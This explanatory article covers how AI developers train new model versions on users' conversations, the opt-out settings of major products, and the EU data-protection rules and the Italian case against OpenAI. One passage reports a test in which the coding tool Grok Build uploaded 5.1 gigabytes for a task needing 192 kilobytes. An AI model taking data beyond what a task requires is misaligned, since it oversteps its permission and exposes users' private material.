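# How AI developers train new model versions on the conversations of earlier ones

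## What is a deployment data flywheel?

A deployment data flywheel is a loop in which a developer deploys an AI model, records how people use it, trains a later version on part of that record, and deploys that version in turn. The name, taken from a heavy wheel that keeps its momentum, implies that a better product attracts more use, which yields more data for the next improvement. *Data Flywheel*, a page by the chip maker NVIDIA, which also sells software for building such loops, describes the loop as self-improving. Improvement isn't guaranteed, however, and a developer can train on its users' conversations and end up with a worse model.

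Engineers also use the term "data flywheel" more loosely. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), about a system that operates graphical interfaces, uses it for a loop in which the current model attempts tasks in training and its attempts become training data for the next round. A deployment data flywheel instead uses data from people using the product.

Developers need such a loop because a language model does not normally learn while people use it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. To serve many users at once, a company runs many copies, or instances, of the same version, all with the same weights. When a user corrects an instance's mistake, the correction becomes part of that conversation's text, and the instance can use it until the conversation ends. But the correction does not change the weights, so the other instances keep making the mistake,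 and so does the first one in a new chat.

Developers have reasons not to update a model's weights with every piece of feedback. Transformer's explanatory article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could then easily teach a model racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose its earlier training, which researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that each update is expensive because it requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety tests.

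### One correction, followed through the loop

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that counts the working days after an invoice date, up to the due date. The chatbot offers the standard working-day function, which also counts the invoice date. She replies that the result is one day too high, the chatbot subtracts one, and she pastes the new formula into her sheet. An hour later, another customer asks the same question and gets the original, faulty formula.

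Because she complained, the interaction log (the stored prompts, answers and user actions) now holds both the error and the correction. If she had subtracted the extra day herself and closed the window, the log would hold the wrong answer with nothing to show it was wrong. Whether the developer may train on that log depends on her type of account, her settings and the law. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, used prompts from people trying out the models on a web page called the Playground, but none from customers running OpenAI's models in production.

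The developer then selects which conversations to use and discards most of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and calls it infeasible to use all of the daily traffic. Meta's pipeline first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. It then groups prompts by similarity and removes near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusts the mix so that, for example, no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. A pipeline like this might remove the bookkeeper's chat at the first step because she had pasted in a client's name, or at the second because many other people had asked about working days that week.

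If her chat survives, it enters training, and here some vocabulary is needed. Developers first train a model on very large text collections, which gives it its general command of language. Post-training follows, and shapes how the model answers and acts; Meta and OpenAI both describe using data from users in this phase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the usual order of work:

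1. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good example answers, written by people or by existing models, and adjusts the weights so that the model tends to reproduce them.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal gives them scores, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Developers can combine reward signals for correctness, safety or how much users like an answer, and the weight they give each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Since people cannot score every answer by hand, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.

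For a new model to learn the right formula from the bookkeeper's complaint, either the training examples must pair her question with that formula or the reward signal must score it above the wrong one. Her complaint guarantees neither. Ouyang and colleagues took the prompts from customers but had 40 contractors write the example answers and rank the models' outputs, so customers' own judgments of the answers weren't used directly in training. Meta's pipeline includes rejection sampling, in which a model generates several new answers to a logged prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score clears a threshold. If all the new answers repeat the extra day and the reward model still scores one of them above the threshold, the next model is trained to imitate the wrong formula.

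A lesson can also be lost, less noticeably, because of where a training example ends. Nie and colleagues run reinforcement learning on fixed stretches of conversation and train only the final reply. If the stretch ends with the bookkeeper's first question, the model can learn to get the formula right. If it ends with her complaint, the model learns how to respond to a complaint, which doesn't help the next customer who needs the formula. Each example is also one of many. The InstructGPT training sets held about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and the weights contain only the combined effect of all the adjustments, with no separate entry for each lesson.

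Training produces checkpoints, saved states of the weights that a developer can test and put into service. OpenAI describes running a candidate through standard test sets, hands-on trials by its own experts and safety evaluations, followed by a small A/B test, in which some users receive the new version while others keep the old one. A checkpoint that has learned from the bookkeeper's correction about working days can still fail for unrelated reasons, and the developer then discards what it learned along with the rest of the checkpoint. If it passes, the developer replaces the old weights with the new ones in every instance at once, and only then can the correction help other users.

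### Memory and retrieval

Many chatbots seem to remember their users without any change to their weights. Transformer gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which stores information from chats in a separate database and uses it much as it would use a link or an attached file. Retrieval works similarly with company documents or web pages. Software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, the text available to the model when it answers. With a memory feature, the bookkeeper might get the right formula next month because the context would include a note from her earlier chat, but that note wouldn't help other customers.

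A memory shared by many users would get around that. Tablan and colleagues tested one on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the AI agent wrote a short rule into a common store, which it could search on later attempts. The model's weights never changed. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate over the four attempts was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its rate was 2.6 times as high. The agent without the memory could already search some 700 policy documents, so the gain came from the stored experience. However, the feedback came from the benchmark's own scoring and was always right, while feedback from customers would not always be. The researchers also work for a company that makes such a system and has an interest in the result.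 The experiment still shows that a correction can spread from one copy of the agent to another without retraining, provided that the agent searches the store and finds the right note.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the public logs of BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, to train a separate, smaller model that ranks 20 candidate replies and picks one. The logs held 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from people. This is a mixed case, because part of the product was trained on users' conversations but the chatbot's own weights stayed the same.

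Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, by contrast, let a deployed model learn. He attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a fixed base model and retrained the adapter every night on that day's work. When the model chose what to learn from, it improved for a while and then got worse. The users were simulated and the models were very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial chatbots. Unlike a flywheel, the design is meant to keep the user's data on the device, so what one copy learns stays with that copy.

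### Logs that teach and logs that only test

A company may store and study conversations without training on them, since developers also use logs to find faults and measure progress. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier project in which Hashimoto and Sassano used people's replies to a virtual assistant to detect its mistakes, but did not train the assistant to avoid them.

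It is good practice to keep some of the logs out of training. A model that has trained on a question may do well on that question and poorly on others like it, so a test on familiar questions can overstate its ability. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split their data by customer, so that nobody whose prompts appeared in the test set had contributed to the training set. Meta also keeps the conversations it uses for evaluation separate from those it uses for training. The bookkeeper's chat could therefore pass every filter and be used only to test whether the next version still makes the mistake.

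This distinction isn't sharp, because developers use tests to choose which checkpoint to release. OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those reactions don't change either version's weights, but they help determine which version everyone gets. Bug-finding can also lead back to training. An engineer who notices a cluster of complaints about off-by-one date errors may write a few dozen new training examples about dates, and the next version will then learn from the complaints indirectly. Meta's training mix includes a category for data collected ad hoc to repair known failures.

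### Earlier loops

The idea is older than chatbots. Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems, which suggest products or films, record what people choose, and use those choices to decide what to suggest next. Tesla has used video from its customers' cars to train its driver-assistance software. Conversations are harder to use than clicks, because the developer has to work out from ordinary language whether the answer was good and what a better one would have been.

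Hancock and colleagues tackled that problem with a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each message how satisfied the other person was. If the person seemed content, their message became an example of how to converse. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and it was later trained to predict the answer. The researchers retrained the bot periodically and measured how often it picked the correct reply out of 20 candidates. Adding 120,000 examples from its own deployment raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot that had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that had started with 131,000. Deployment data therefore helped more when other data were scarce. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the bot's own replies as examples. The "users" were paid crowdworkers told to chat naturally, and customers with something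 to get done may be less patient with a bot that asks for help.

InstructGPT brought a version of the loop to a commercial language model. OpenAI wanted prompts written as instructions, but people seldom sent these to GPT-3, its existing model, because GPT-3 was not very good at following them. So contractors wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the contractors' examples and offered it on the Playground, with a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what people typed there. The prompts people sent to this early model then supplied most of the data for its successors. This was a flywheel because a somewhat better product attracted the kind of use that OpenAI needed to build a better one.

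On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. That figure reflects the whole procedure, including the contractors' work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the customers' prompts. A comparison with training on public data comes closer. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a model given only supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's own examples. The public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification. OpenAI could see from real logs what customers wanted, and nearly half of their requests were for generated text.

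### Months or hours

One cycle of the flywheel can take anywhere from hours to months. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical overview of language models, puts the normal cycle for updating a deployed model at weeks to months. Known cases fit that range. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Meta went through 15 versions of its character model between January 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. A wholly new model usually takes longer than an update. Some updates are much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the coding company Cursor can release a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours.

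A faster loop also keeps feedback more relevant to the model in training. Feedback describes the mistakes of the version that received it, so some of it no longer applies once a new version replaces that one. Researchers call data on-policy when they come from the version being trained, and a short cycle keeps the data close to on-policy. Hancock and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they retrained a bot halfway through collecting feedback. It ended up 0.4 percentage points more accurate than a bot that collected the same amount in one go.

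People disagree about how much the largest AI developers learn from the use of their models. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an opinion essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that AI labs are throwing away their most valuable data. It estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and argues that this work does almost nothing to improve them, although only real use reveals which mistakes a model makes in real organisations. Meta's and Cursor's loops are exceptions, but both companies work in areas where users react within minutes or hours. The essay's argument is stronger for tasks such as building a business or winning a court case, where the outcome may take months to arrive and may never appear in the log.

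## Whose conversations are used for training, and who decides?

If the bookkeeper uses a personal account, the developer can usually train on her chats until she turns off a setting. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among the services that work this way. If her firm pays for the account, the developer usually leaves her chats out of training unless the firm agrees to share them.

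According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the paid personal plans, Plus and Pro, start with the same training setting as people on the free plan.

### Personal and business accounts

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT's business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. Similarly, the training setting Anthropic described in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API.

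The rules can differ within a single product. The setting applies to a programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through a personal plan, but not to one who uses it through the API. Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot conversations inside Word, Excel and its other Microsoft 365 apps, even for household subscribers, but it may train on the bookkeeper's request for a formula if she types it into the consumer Copilot app instead.

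Sometimes someone other than the user decides whether a conversation can be used for training. Only the owner of an organisation's OpenAI account can agree to share its API data, and a workplace or school administrator controls the activity settings for Google's Gemini. OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account. A client whose invoice a bookkeeper pastes into a chat has no setting to turn off. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Meta promises not to link outside information about people who don't use Muse, its new personal assistant, to any Meta account.

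Business customers don't always control what a developer stores, either. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping user data for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support its safety work, although it had agreed with several customers to retain nothing. The article also describes a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Users who consider only what they type can therefore misjudge how much data a developer holds.

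### Free use in exchange for data

Data sharing is off by default for API customers, but OpenAI gives some of them free tokens (the fragments of text by which it bills) for turning it on. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, qualifying organisations get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. The free tokens cover only traffic the customer shares, so a company can share one project and pay as usual for the rest.

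OpenAI also lets customers run up to seven tests a week on its models for free if they share those tests. It charges customers less to use a model they have customised through reinforcement learning if they share the data they used to customise it. OpenAI uses the shared data to train models, study usage and measure quality. Each customer must confirm that it has permission to share the data, and accounts with a zero-retention agreement can't take part.

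Paying subscribers to ChatGPT and Claude get the same training default as free users, so the idea that people provide their conversations in exchange for free access doesn't fit well. Meta doesn't describe Muse as that kind of exchange either. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as expecting to fund free use by taking a small fee from transactions.

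### The settings compared

The rules for personal accounts differ in detail. Google publishes its rules in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and xAI (2025) answers questions about Grok on its website. News reports add some details. Scripps News quotes the wording of Meta's setting for Muse, and Thubron's *GitHub Copilot will use your data for AI training by default* describes the terms of the coding assistant from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service.

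| Company and product | Training by default? | Left out of training | How long chats are kept | Effect of opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Business, education and healthcare workspaces; API; temporary chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | New conversations only |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, but users had to confirm a choice in 2025 | Work, government and education versions; API; incognito chats | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | New chats stay out and go after 30 days |
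| Google, Gemini | Yes, according to Engadget | Temporary chats; work and school accounts may have other terms | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them | Future chats stay out and go after 72 hours |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Organisational accounts; Microsoft 365 apps; under-18s; signed-out users; six countries | 18 months | Future conversations only |
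| Meta, Muse and Meta AI | Yes for both | Muse: interactions containing private messages | Muse: the user can delete everything with a reset | Muse: earlier interactions too. Meta AI: no opt-out in the US, according to Engadget |
| xAI, Grok | Yes, according to Engadget | Business customers; private chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | New conversations only |
| GitHub, Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | Business and Enterprise plans; code merely stored in private repositories | Thubron gives no period | Opt-outs made before the change still count |

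### What an opt-out covers

Most opt-outs apply only to later conversations. If the bookkeeper switches off training in ChatGPT today, OpenAI may still use last month's chat about working days. She can delete that chat, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception for chats already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

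Meta goes further with Muse, where a change to the setting also applies to previous interactions, according to wording quoted by Scripps News. That can keep old conversations out of the next training run, but it doesn't remove their influence on a model already trained on them.

A user with a single sensitive question can open a temporary chat without changing the general setting. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats and may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its AI models on them. Grok's equivalent is Private Chat, which xAI deletes within 30 days. According to Scripps News, Anthropic never trains on Claude's incognito conversations.

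Rating an answer can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. If the bookkeeper opts out and then clicks the thumbs-down on a wrong formula, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects the rating and up to 24 hours of preceding chats, including any uploaded files and material from connected apps, and may keep all this for three years. xAI mentions only the feedback itself. The companies treat a rating as a voluntary contribution, which is reasonable for the rated answer but harder to defend for a client's file that she uploaded the same morning for a different task.

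Safety work is another exception. Even if people have opted out, OpenAI may use what they type in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, to improve its models so that it can strengthen its safeguards against misuse. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may still process conversations that users report or that it flags for safety review. After an opt-out, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect its services and the public, but says it won't train its AI models on them unless the user sends feedback. Opting out also doesn't stop Google from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services.

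One opt-out setting doesn't always cover a whole product. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the wider contents of a user's coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change it. ChatGPT's voice mode also has its own control. Google uses typed chats for training by default, but uses audio and video from live conversations only if the user opts in.

Companies differ in how they treat the conversations of people who don't sign in. Microsoft doesn't train on them. OpenAI lets these users opt out, but saves the choice only in that browser. xAI gives them no way to opt out in some regions outside the EU and the UK, so using Grok without an account can give people less control over training than signing in.

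### Can users of Meta's assistant opt out in the United States?

Two press accounts from September 2026 differ on whether Meta's US users can opt out of training because they describe different products. Engadget reports that US users have no way to opt out for Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Scripps News tells readers where to find the opt-out switch for Muse.

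Meta confirms in its UK announcement that the Muse setting is on by default and that users can turn it off at any time. That alone doesn't establish what American users get, but Fried and Scripps News, both writing for American readers, describe the same default and opt-out. Fried adds that some of Muse's privacy protections don't extend to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or its own app.

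The evidence for Meta AI itself is weaker. Meta states in *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, a help page for the Meta AI app, that it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve them, and it mentions no opt-out next to that statement. This is consistent with Engadget's report but doesn't prove it. People in the EU and the UK can object through a form, according to Engadget. So Americans can very probably opt out in Muse, but probably can't in Meta AI.

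Engadget's *How to stop Meta training its AI models* describes a new, separate opt-out for images that AI features on Meta's smart glasses collect. People with several pairs must change the setting on each, and opting out may disable features such as visual reminders.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic started training on consumer chats by default later than its rivals. According to Wheeler, who tracks changes in companies' terms for Open Terms Archive, Anthropic had previously trained on them only if users opted in. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions.

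Anthropic put the question to new users when they signed up and to existing users in a pop-up window. It first set a deadline of 28 September and later moved it to 8 October. After that date, people had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed.

The answer also determined how long Anthropic would store the chats. The period stayed at 30 days for users who refused and rose to five years for those who agreed, including for any feedback they sent. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety improvements. EMARKETER reported that some Reddit users were reconsidering Claude because of it, and warned that people might accept the terms without realising how long Anthropic would keep their data.

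Anthropic's summary of changes to its privacy policy presents training on chats as something users permit, saying the company may use them "if you choose to allow us to". Wheeler calls the same change a move from opt-in to opt-out. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also describes training as the default, which users must refuse if they don't want it. EMARKETER reports that Anthropic had set training to "on".

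Both descriptions have a basis. Anthropic made existing users go through a screen that contained the choice, but the switch was already on, so anyone who accepted the terms without touching it had agreed to training. "Opt-out" is the more accurate word for that, though the pop-up made the choice easier to notice than a switch in a settings menu would have been.

### GitHub Copilot's change of April 2026

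GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on data from people using the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot unless they opted out. The change didn't apply to Business and Enterprise customers. Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub collect their data for product improvement stayed opted out.

A coding assistant can record much more than a chatbot. Thubron's list of what GitHub may collect includes prompts and suggestions, as well as the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure, how the user moves through it, and ratings. GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. GitHub said it was extending the practice to customers because training on data from Microsoft employees had improved results.

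Much of the concern was about private repositories, where programmers keep code that they don't publish. GitHub says it won't train on this code "at rest", meaning while it is only stored. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub may collect the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code from that session. Thubron remarks that many developers probably won't find much comfort in this distinction. Copilot needs nearby code to make useful suggestions, so GitHub is most likely to receive the parts of a private project that someone works on most.

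When Thubron wrote, GitHub's announcement on its community site had drawn 117 thumbs-down votes and many angry comments. Those votes came from people who had found the post and cared enough to respond, so they don't show how many Copilot users opted out.

### The arguments over the default

Developers train on conversations mainly to make their models better. OpenAI says that training on users' real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic expects its models to improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and flag fewer harmless conversations. Microsoft wants a wide range of conversations so that Copilot handles regional languages and cultural references well.

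A developer could accept all of these reasons for training on conversations and still ask users first. Microsoft's reason comes closest to supporting training by default, because people who volunteer their chats may differ from those who don't. But Microsoft doesn't train on conversations from Brazil, China (except Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, so its data has large regional gaps. It says it may expand gradually, in line with local privacy laws.

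Another argument for training on chats by default is that individual users have little reason to opt in. One person's chats make almost no difference to the next version, and people who opt out get the same improved model as everyone else. If developers asked for permission, many users might decline even though they would like the model to improve. OpenAI suggests that sharing helps its models solve "your specific problems", but that benefit must be very small for any single user.

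Critics object that leaving a default setting unchanged doesn't amount to agreement. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies whose defaults let them train on anything people type, including medical records. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, led the 2025 paper *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which examined how leading AI companies collect data. She told Kantrowitz that the wording of the settings was "obscuring what they're really doing by appealing to your social good". She thinks it makes people feel they will harm the product if they refuse.

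Her criticism fits some labels better than others. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone" and Meta labels its own "Help improve our AI", neither of which mentions training or the user's data. Google's "Keep Activity" sounds like a setting for saving history. GitHub's label, "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training", describes the switch plainly. GitHub's users were still angry, so clearer wording doesn't resolve the objection to the default.

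Users who refuse can also lose features. Until April 2024, people who opted out of training in ChatGPT had to give up their chat history. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* reports that OpenAI then separated the two. Google still controls both with one setting, Keep Activity. When it is off, Gemini stops saving new chats to the user's activity, and some connected apps stop working. Someone who leaves it on may want the history and have no view about training.

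How much the default matters depends on how many people change it. OpenAI and xAI don't give that number on the pages that explain their settings, and a setting left on looks the same whether the user agreed to it, forgot about it or never found it. One of OpenAI's offers is indirect evidence that defaults matter. The company gives API customers free tokens for turning sharing on, which suggests it expects fewer of them to do so without a reward.

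## What does the law require before conversations are used?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis before it trains a model on conversations that contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The two relevant bases for this training are consent and legitimate interest. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU.

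Under the GDPR, consent means that a person freely agrees to a specific use of their data, knowing what that use is, through a clear action. Leaving a switch as it was isn't such an action. The switch Anthropic showed its users in 2025 was already on, so leaving it on would be hard to defend as consent.

A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask people first. It must show that it has a good reason to use the data, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its reason. People can object, but ordinarily they must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

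A company might also argue that training is part of the contract under which it provides the service. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to remove every reference to contract as its basis for training on users' data, and to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. If OpenAI chose legitimate interest, it had to give users in Italy an easy way to object. It did, and offered an opt-out form. The order bound only OpenAI, but it shows how an opt-out setting can fit European law when the company never asks for consent.

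### The legitimate-interest test

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the test applies to AI models. The opinion is guidance. The EDPB (2024) addressed it to regulators, who should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations, while companies answer to the GDPR itself. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass three steps:

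1. It must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. The company fails this step if it could achieve the same thing just as effectively in a less intrusive way, for instance with a model that uses no personal data.
3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data. Regulators consider how private the data are, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect this use.

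Users' expectations are a particular difficulty for a data flywheel. Someone who mentions a bad knee to a chatbot expects the answer to take it into account, but may not expect the message to help train the next model. The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether a company uses data only to adapt the service for one person or to change it for all customers. Training on logs changes it for all customers. The EDPB adds that mentioning a use in the privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people can expect it.

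The EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding, expressed similar doubts in a 2023 case about Meta. It accepted that improving a product could in principle be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights in Meta's case, especially when the user was a child, given the scale of the data use, its effect on users and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it.

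A company that seems likely to fail the third step can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, or waiting between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to exercise their rights. It also suggests letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts, which goes further than the ordinary right to object. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards. An opt-out switch like ChatGPT's therefore strengthens a company's case but doesn't guarantee that it passes.

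### One chat about someone else's illness

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a chatbot to write a payment reminder to a client. She names him and says he has fallen behind because he is having chemotherapy. She uses a personal account and has left the training setting on.

The developer would probably pass the first step, since it wants to improve a chatbot that helps people write letters. The second step is harder, because a model can learn to write a tactful reminder without knowing who the client is, so the developer doesn't seem to need his name. The EDPB considers invented names especially suitable when the content of the personal data doesn't matter to the task, and gives the training of language models as an example. Even an invented name may not be enough if the letter also mentions his bakery and the village it is in.

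At the third step, the bookkeeper and her client are in very different positions. She has an account, has had a chance to read the terms and can opt out, while he may never have used the chatbot. The EDPB distinguishes first-party data, which a company collects from the people concerned, from third-party data, which it gets from someone else. The bookkeeper's chat contains first-party data about her and third-party data about him. He doesn't know that the developer has a record of his illness, so in practice he can't object or ask the developer to delete it, and a waiting period before training wouldn't help him. Unless the developer removes the details that identify him, his rights very probably outweigh its interest in using the chat.

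Passing all three steps wouldn't be enough, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data and some other sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. The client could give explicit consent, but nobody has asked him. Another exception covers information that a person has clearly chosen to make public, but he told only his bookkeeper. On a plain reading of the law, the developer can't train on this chat while it still identifies him.

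In the Meta case, the Court of Justice also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Read strictly, that could make it unlawful to train on a large batch of chats because one of them mentions chemotherapy.

Removing sensitive chats before training may not count as separating the data, because a filter usually works on chats the developer has already stored, while the court referred to the moment of collection. The EDPB doesn't resolve the point, since it repeats the court's ruling but leaves sensitive data out of its analysis.

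The GDPR doesn't apply to fully anonymised conversations. But to anonymise a conversation, the developer would have to make it impossible to identify anyone it relates to by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, and deleting names may not achieve that.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

The European Commission proposed easier rules for AI developers in its "Digital Omnibus" package of November 2025. As Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains, lawmakers then separated the changes to the EU's AI Act from the rest so they could extend deadlines due in August 2026. The GDPR proposals moved more slowly.

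Two of them would have directly affected the use of chats. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies can use legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would have covered sensitive data that appear in AI training incidentally, such as the client's illness in the bookkeeper's letter. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data with the identifying details replaced would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no means of identifying the people described.

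The member states opposed Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the EU's data protection authorities had supported the change in February, on condition that it included safeguards.

Rejecting Article 88c, a special GDPR article for AI, doesn't stop AI developers from relying on legitimate interest, which is already in the GDPR. The EDPB's opinion explains how they can do so. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that Article 88c would have clarified the law without transforming it. It also argues that the right to object probably would not have protected people much, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

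The exception for sensitive data would have made more difference. Developers can already argue that improving a chatbot is a legitimate interest, but that argument doesn't allow them to use sensitive data such as the details of the client's chemotherapy. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the member states, recommended adopting both articles. Neither article was law when the piece appeared in June 2026, so the existing legitimate-interest test and ban on using sensitive data still applied.

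### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian case began with a leak on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible. On 30 March, the Garante temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy. It agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI met the conditions in its April order, including the new legal basis and the tool for objecting, but it continued to investigate.

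The investigation ended with the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Besides the legal basis for training, the Garante objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks, its failure to report the leak to the regulator and its handling of an earlier information campaign.

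ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the Garante as finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis". The narrower charge, as the court later summarised it, was that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis before it started using personal data for training. A company could fail on that point even if legitimate interest would have justified the training.

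OpenAI told the Garante that it trained its models on public web pages, licensed material, and information from users and its own paid trainers. It said that since ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, its privacy notice had named legitimate interest as the legal basis for improving the service, and users had been able to opt out. It admitted that non-users could not opt out at first. It also said it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights during the period in question, and inferred that users had suffered no harm.

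OpenAI began documenting its legitimate-interest assessment on 11 January 2023, six weeks after launching ChatGPT, whereas the EDPB expects companies to make that assessment at the outset. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had applied only once people in the EU discovered and used ChatGPT. The Garante replied that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service, and that OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world.

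On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision without ruling on these arguments. It found that the Garante was no longer the right authority to make the decision. When a company's use of data affects several EU countries, the GDPR normally makes the regulator in the country where the company has its main or only EU base the lead regulator. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, about nine months before the Garante's decision.

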